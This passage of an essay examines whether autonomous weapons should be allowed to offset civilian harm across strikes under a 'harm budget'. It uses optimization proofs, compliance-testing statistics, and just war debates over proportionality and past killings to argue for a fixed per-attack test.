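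All of this requires access to the simulator and the training program. A state that buys a finished weapon from abroad may have neither, so its legal review under Article 36 could miss that harm in one attack is being offset against another. The state could ask the manufacturer for the exact form of the constraint, which would show whether harm is clipped before or after it is averaged.

A weapon can pass both tests and still make unlawful attacks, for instance if its price for harm was too low under every mix. So the inspector also has to count excessive strikes directly. Belzner and Wirsing describe a way to state how confident such a count should make us. Before any trials, it treats every possible rate of compliance as equally likely. After n independent trials with no violation, the confidence that the true rate is at least p is

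$$1-p^{\,n+1}.$$

Reaching 95% confidence that at least 99% of engagements comply takes 298 trials without a violation. Reaching the same confidence for 99.9% takes 2,994, and a weapon that just met that standard would still make about 0.6 excessive strikes, on average, in a patrol of 600 engagements. No number of trials can establish that the rate is exactly 100%. The result also applies only to the mix of situations tested, so an inspector who adds easy ones will get a better figure from the same weapon.

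## Would allowing offsets save civilian lives overall?

Preventing offsetting may lead to more civilian deaths as well as less military advantage. A harm budget requires every strike to gain the same minimum military advantage per expected death, and applying one minimum to all strikes achieves the resulting total advantage with the fewest expected deaths. Someone could therefore defend offsetting on humanitarian grounds, but a fixed test applied to each attack also sets a common minimum, without any offsetting.

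### Why a common price causes the least harm

Suppose one crew has to refuse strike F, worth 9 points with 3 expected deaths, while another crew may make strike G, worth 9 points with 6 expected deaths. Making F instead of G would gain the same 9 points with three fewer expected deaths. At a common price of 2 points per expected death, F scores 3 and G scores −3, so the crews would make F and refuse G.

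The general proof is short. Let A(x) be the total advantage of a plan x and H(x) its expected deaths, and let x\* be the plan that maximizes A − λH at some price λ above zero. For every other plan x,

$$A(x)-\lambda H(x)\le A(x^*)-\lambda H(x^*), \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda\big(H(x)-H(x^*)\big)\ge A(x)-A(x^*).$$

If x gains at least as much advantage as x\*, the right-hand side of the second inequality is at least zero. Since λ is positive, H(x) must then be at least H(x\*), so no plan can match the advantage of x\* with fewer expected deaths.

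This mirrors the earlier result that such a plan gains the most within its budget. Brooks and Geoffrion call that earlier result Everett's main theorem. The proof doesn't assume that the strikes are independent. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, although it may not find one.

The guarantee does not hold when the price is zero, because harm then doesn't affect the score. It also covers only the totals that some price reaches. In the four-strike example, a commander who needed 12 points could make strike B alone, with 2 expected deaths. But A yields more points per death than B, so any price low enough to permit B also permits A, and the weapon makes both, with 3 expected deaths. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves that multipliers have a related limit in yes-or-no choices, where they can find an optimal solution only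 if it is an extreme point, or corner, of a convex set that describes the problem.

### Why a flat cap does worse

A flat cap on expected deaths applies regardless of what a strike gains. A cap of 5 rules out a strike worth 100 points with 6 expected deaths but allows one worth 1 point with 5. Gaining 100 points from such 1-point strikes would take 100 of them, with 500 expected deaths in total.

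The loss can be large even in less extreme cases. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, give an example of a government agency choosing among five projects with a limited resource. The last two columns below compare capping each project at 30, a rule not in their example, with funding every project that yields more than 2 units of benefit per unit of resource.

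| Project | Benefit | Resource used | Benefit per unit | Cap of 30 | Ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | No | No |
| Total benefit | | | | 120 | 140 |
| Total resource | | | | 60 | 50 |

Choosing projects by ratio produces more benefit for less money than the cap, because the cap accepts project 1, which is small but poor value, and rejects project 3, which is large but good value. Weinstein and Zeckhauser explain that the best selection always funds every project above some critical ratio and refuses every project below it. With a budget of 70, the agency would fund projects 3 and 4 and two-thirds of project 2, for a benefit of 180. They assume that projects can be divided because they consider lotteries "clearly inappropriate"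 for public spending, but strikes cannot be divided in this way.

If we replace the resource with deaths, the example supports pricing harm over capping it. The example is a weaker criticism of the caps real armies used, because those armies also judged separately whether the harm was proportionate.

### The same strikes without offsetting

According to Weinstein and Zeckhauser, the critical ratio is the cut-off for each project, the weight that turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, and the shadow price of the budget. So a legal test that requires 2 points per death selects the same strikes as a harm budget whose shadow price is 2, apart from strikes exactly at the cut-off. The least-harm proof applies to both because it requires only a common price, not a budget.

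In the four-strike example, a test of 2 points per death and a budget of 6 deaths both select A, B and C at first. They give different results once precautions are taken at B and C. The test still yields 31 points, now with 1 expected death, while the budget lets the weapon also strike D five times out of eight, for 36 points and 6 expected deaths. Both plans cause the least harm possible for what they gain, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either. Offsetting has only lowered the threshold from 2 points per death to 1, which adds five expected deaths for five more points.

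Just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when war is morally permissible, offers a parallel. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) separates two requirements for going to war. Necessity fails if a less destructive course would achieve the same goods, while proportionality compares the harm with the goods themselves. A war can be the only way to achieve certain goods and still do too much harm for their sake. The least-harm proof establishes something much like necessity. It shows that nobody can gain 36 points with fewer than 6 expected deaths, but not that the last five points are worth five lives.

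Engineers have good reasons to prefer a limit to a fixed penalty. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, reports that finding the right penalty usually takes repeated training runs. In one of its comparisons, training with a limit reached 84% accuracy. Among the fixed penalties that met the limit, the one closest to it reached 74%. The paper also constructs a problem that no fixed penalty can solve correctly. These advantages matter if the designer wants to hit a particular total. If the law requires a particular ratio, though, that ratio is already known, and a method that adjusts it to hit a total is unsuitable.

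### Where the two rules still conflict

A campaign may need more advantage than the fixed test yields. Before the precautions, the test of 2 points per death yields at most 31 points. If the commander needs an average of 35, the way to get there with the fewest additional expected deaths is to make attack D half the time, which adds 4. The commander could do this without a harm budget by lowering the test to 1 point per death, which D just passes. But somebody would then have to defend that number openly, whereas under a budget the advantage required per death reaches 1 point without anyone having decided that a death is worth so little.

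Some needs of this kind should be counted in the strike's value. If destroying D's target would let an army cross a river, D may be worth far more than 8 points and may pass the original test. The conflict remains when the extra points serve only the general aims of the campaign, which the law does not count when assessing each attack.

Refusing to strike D can also lead to civilian deaths. Suppose the strike would end a siege in which another 20 civilians would otherwise die. The strike would then save 12 people on balance. The proportionality rule leaves little room for this argument, because lives saved later are not in themselves a concrete and direct military advantage, but it is a serious moral argument. It does not support offsetting, however, because the siege would be an equally strong reason to strike D even if the precautions at B and C had failed.

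The rules also conflict if the legal threshold varies with context. Changes in military value don't cause this problem, because a radar that matters more today can be given more points. Suppose, however, that the law required 4 points per death in occupied territory, where the attacker has more control, and only 1 at the front. If F is in an occupied town and G is at the front, F fails with 3 points per death and G passes with 1.5. The attacker could then lawfully kill six people to gain 9 points, but could not kill three for the same gain.

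A common price would save three lives here, assuming that the attacker will gain the 9 points either way. If the thresholds differ only because two commanders judge differently, the army could agree on a single standard and save the same three people without a budget. The conflict is harder to remove if the thresholds differ because the law deliberately gives people under occupation more protection, since a common price would take that extra protection away.

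### What the people near the target could object

The people near F could object that their deaths are excessive by the standard meant to protect them, and that the safety of people near G does not benefit them. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Someone who accepts pain at the dentist gets the healthy teeth, but when one person dies and another lives, nobody has both the loss and the gain. The people near D could make the same objection.

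The ethics of compensation gives the objection some support. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that civilians who suffer collateral harm have a claim to compensation even if the harm was proportionate. If a permissible attack leaves the attacker owing compensation to particular people, sparing someone else can hardly provide it. The harm to those people may therefore still matter even when sparing others offsets it in the total, although this doesn't prove that the attack was wrong.

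A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reply that the people near G are separate persons too. If the attacker strikes G, six people die, and the survival of the three near F does not compensate them. Respect for individuals is not obviously a reason to choose the larger number of deaths. Before a war, when civilians do not know where they will be when the bombs fall, each would have a lower chance of dying under the common price.

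Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, distinguishes two kinds of reasons to help people, which explains why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Some reasons come from the value of people's well-being, and ignoring one of these need not wrong anyone in particular. Others come from people's equal moral status, and ignoring one of these fails to show a particular person respect. A total of expected deaths captures the first kind fairly well but leaves out the second, since replacing one victim with another does not change the total. Strict utilitarians accept only the first kind, so they have no reason to object to the replacement.

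People who take individual rights seriously usually still allow some killing for the sake of others. In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan (2015) describes a lesser-evil justification for harming people who have done nothing to forfeit their rights, which applies when the harm is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others who are equally innocent. The standard example is diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

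D does not meet this condition, because the deaths there save nobody at B. The precautions protect the people near B whether or not the weapon goes on to strike D. F comes closer to meeting it, since striking F means that the attacker no longer has to strike G. But the attacker could leave both alone and spare all nine people. Striking F gains the attacker 9 points of advantage, so the attacker still has to show that this advantage is important enough to justify killing three people.

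Consequentialists should not want a harm budget either. They have to decide how much advantage a life is worth, and a market closing near B gives them no reason to change the answer. If a life is worth 2 points, striking D gains 8 points of advantage but does harm worth 16, both before and after the precautions. Consequentialism therefore supports a fixed common price, which rejects D just as the separate test does. Its disagreement with the law is about cases like F and G.

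### Do earlier killings change what is permissible now?

When a weapon tracks its remaining budget, its past attacks affect whether it strikes again. Philosophers have debated a similar question about wars that go worse than expected. Suppose a just cause is important enough to justify killing up to 1,000 civilians as a side effect. The army has killed 1,000 without winning, but there is now good evidence that it could win by killing at most 500 more. On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the army must stop because it has used up its allowance. On the Prospective View, which he defends, the earlier deaths no longer count directly, and the army may continue if the remaining harm is proportionate to the remaining good.

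McMahan argues from a version of the trolley case. Five people are in danger, and for the sake of argument a bystander may kill at most two others to save them. The bystander pulls the switch, but it malfunctions and kills two people near the track. After a quick repair, pulling it again would save the five and kill one. That would bring the total killed to three, but McMahan considers the two earlier deaths irrelevant because the choice is now between one further death and five. He thinks it would be strange if a second bystander were allowed to repair and pull the switch but the first were not. Likewise, a second state may start a new war for the same just cause in which 500 people would die, so it seems arbitrary to forbid the original state from doing the same.

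He had been attracted to the Quota View himself, and says that Victor Tadros changed his mind, largely through these arguments. In a later essay, "Past Killings and Proportionality in War" (2018), Tadros distinguished four positions. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts all four into one formula:

$$\text{further deaths allowed}=\text{original allowance}-w\times\text{deaths so far}.$$

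Here w is the weight of a past death. In Uzan's example, saving 50,000 people could justify 10,000 innocent deaths in a war, but the war has already caused 10,000 deaths without saving anyone.

| View | Weight of a past death, w | Further deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 0 |
| Discount | 80%, for example | 2,000 |
| Prospective | 0% | 10,000 |
| Addition | −20%, for example | 12,000 |

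On the Addition view, earlier deaths are a reason to continue fighting, perhaps so that the dead will not have died in vain. McMahan thinks this can matter for soldiers who died for a just cause, but gives it little or no weight as a reason to kill innocent people.

None of the four views supports offsetting if the formula applies to a single attack. D is worth 8 points, so at 2 points per death its own allowance is 4 deaths. If nobody has died so far, the second term is zero and all four views allow 4 deaths, half of the 8 that D would cause. Past restraint can at most leave this allowance unchanged. The formula would have to count people spared as negative deaths to raise it to 8. The Addition view can raise the allowance, but only because of earlier deaths, not restraint.

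The Quota View looks more favourable if the allowance covers a whole war, because fewer civilian deaths in spring then leave more of the allowance for summer. But the allowance limits only the total number of deaths, and each attack must still be proportionate in itself.

Defenders of the Quota View worry that without it the killing could continue indefinitely. Fabre (2014) argues in *War Exit Ethics* that a state fighting a just war may have to seek peace before achieving its aims. Rodin (2015) describes the resulting dilemma in *The War Trap*: forward-looking reasoning can justify contributing to a project that is unjust as a whole. Uzan replies that long runs of bad luck are rare. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed or to kill one person, someone who keeps trying until one succeeds will kill one person on average. With a 10% chance of success the average is nine, but at those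 odds the first attempt would already have been disproportionate.

That reply doesn't apply to a campaign against many different targets. A thousand proportionate strikes with 3 expected deaths each will kill about 3,000 people even if every strike succeeds. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) warns that an army could conceal a broader attack on civilians behind a series of attacks it calls proportionate. This is a good reason to add a limit on total deaths, as proposals for strategic proportionality would.

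Lazar takes a middle position, the Discount View. Each time rescuers kill people in a failed attempt to save the same five, the five have a weaker claim to another attempt, although saving them always remains worth some risk. If five different people take their place on the track, the new five have an undiminished claim, because nobody has died for their sake. So even if earlier deaths count, it matters whom the rescuers were trying to save. A harm budget would add up the harm from a raid to protect one town and a raid to protect another, without making this distinction.

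These arguments apply most directly to a weapon that tracks its budget. Such a weapon refuses D when it has little budget left but accepts an identical D when it has more, which the Prospective View rules out. The arguments apply less to simultaneous strikes, because none of the deaths has happened yet and the attacker can still prevent all of them. Even if a planner claims to be judging B and D together as future strikes, the planner can still choose B without D, and adding D causes 8 deaths for 8 points whatever happens at B.

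McMahan's second bystander suggests a further test for simultaneous attacks. Suppose two crews, unaware of each other, strike B and D in the same minute. It would be odd if the strike on D were excessive in that case but acceptable when one computer controlled both weapons. This extends McMahan's argument by analogy and assumes that B and D are separate attacks. Lazar leaves open what the proper unit of proportionality is and regards this as a problem every theory has to solve.
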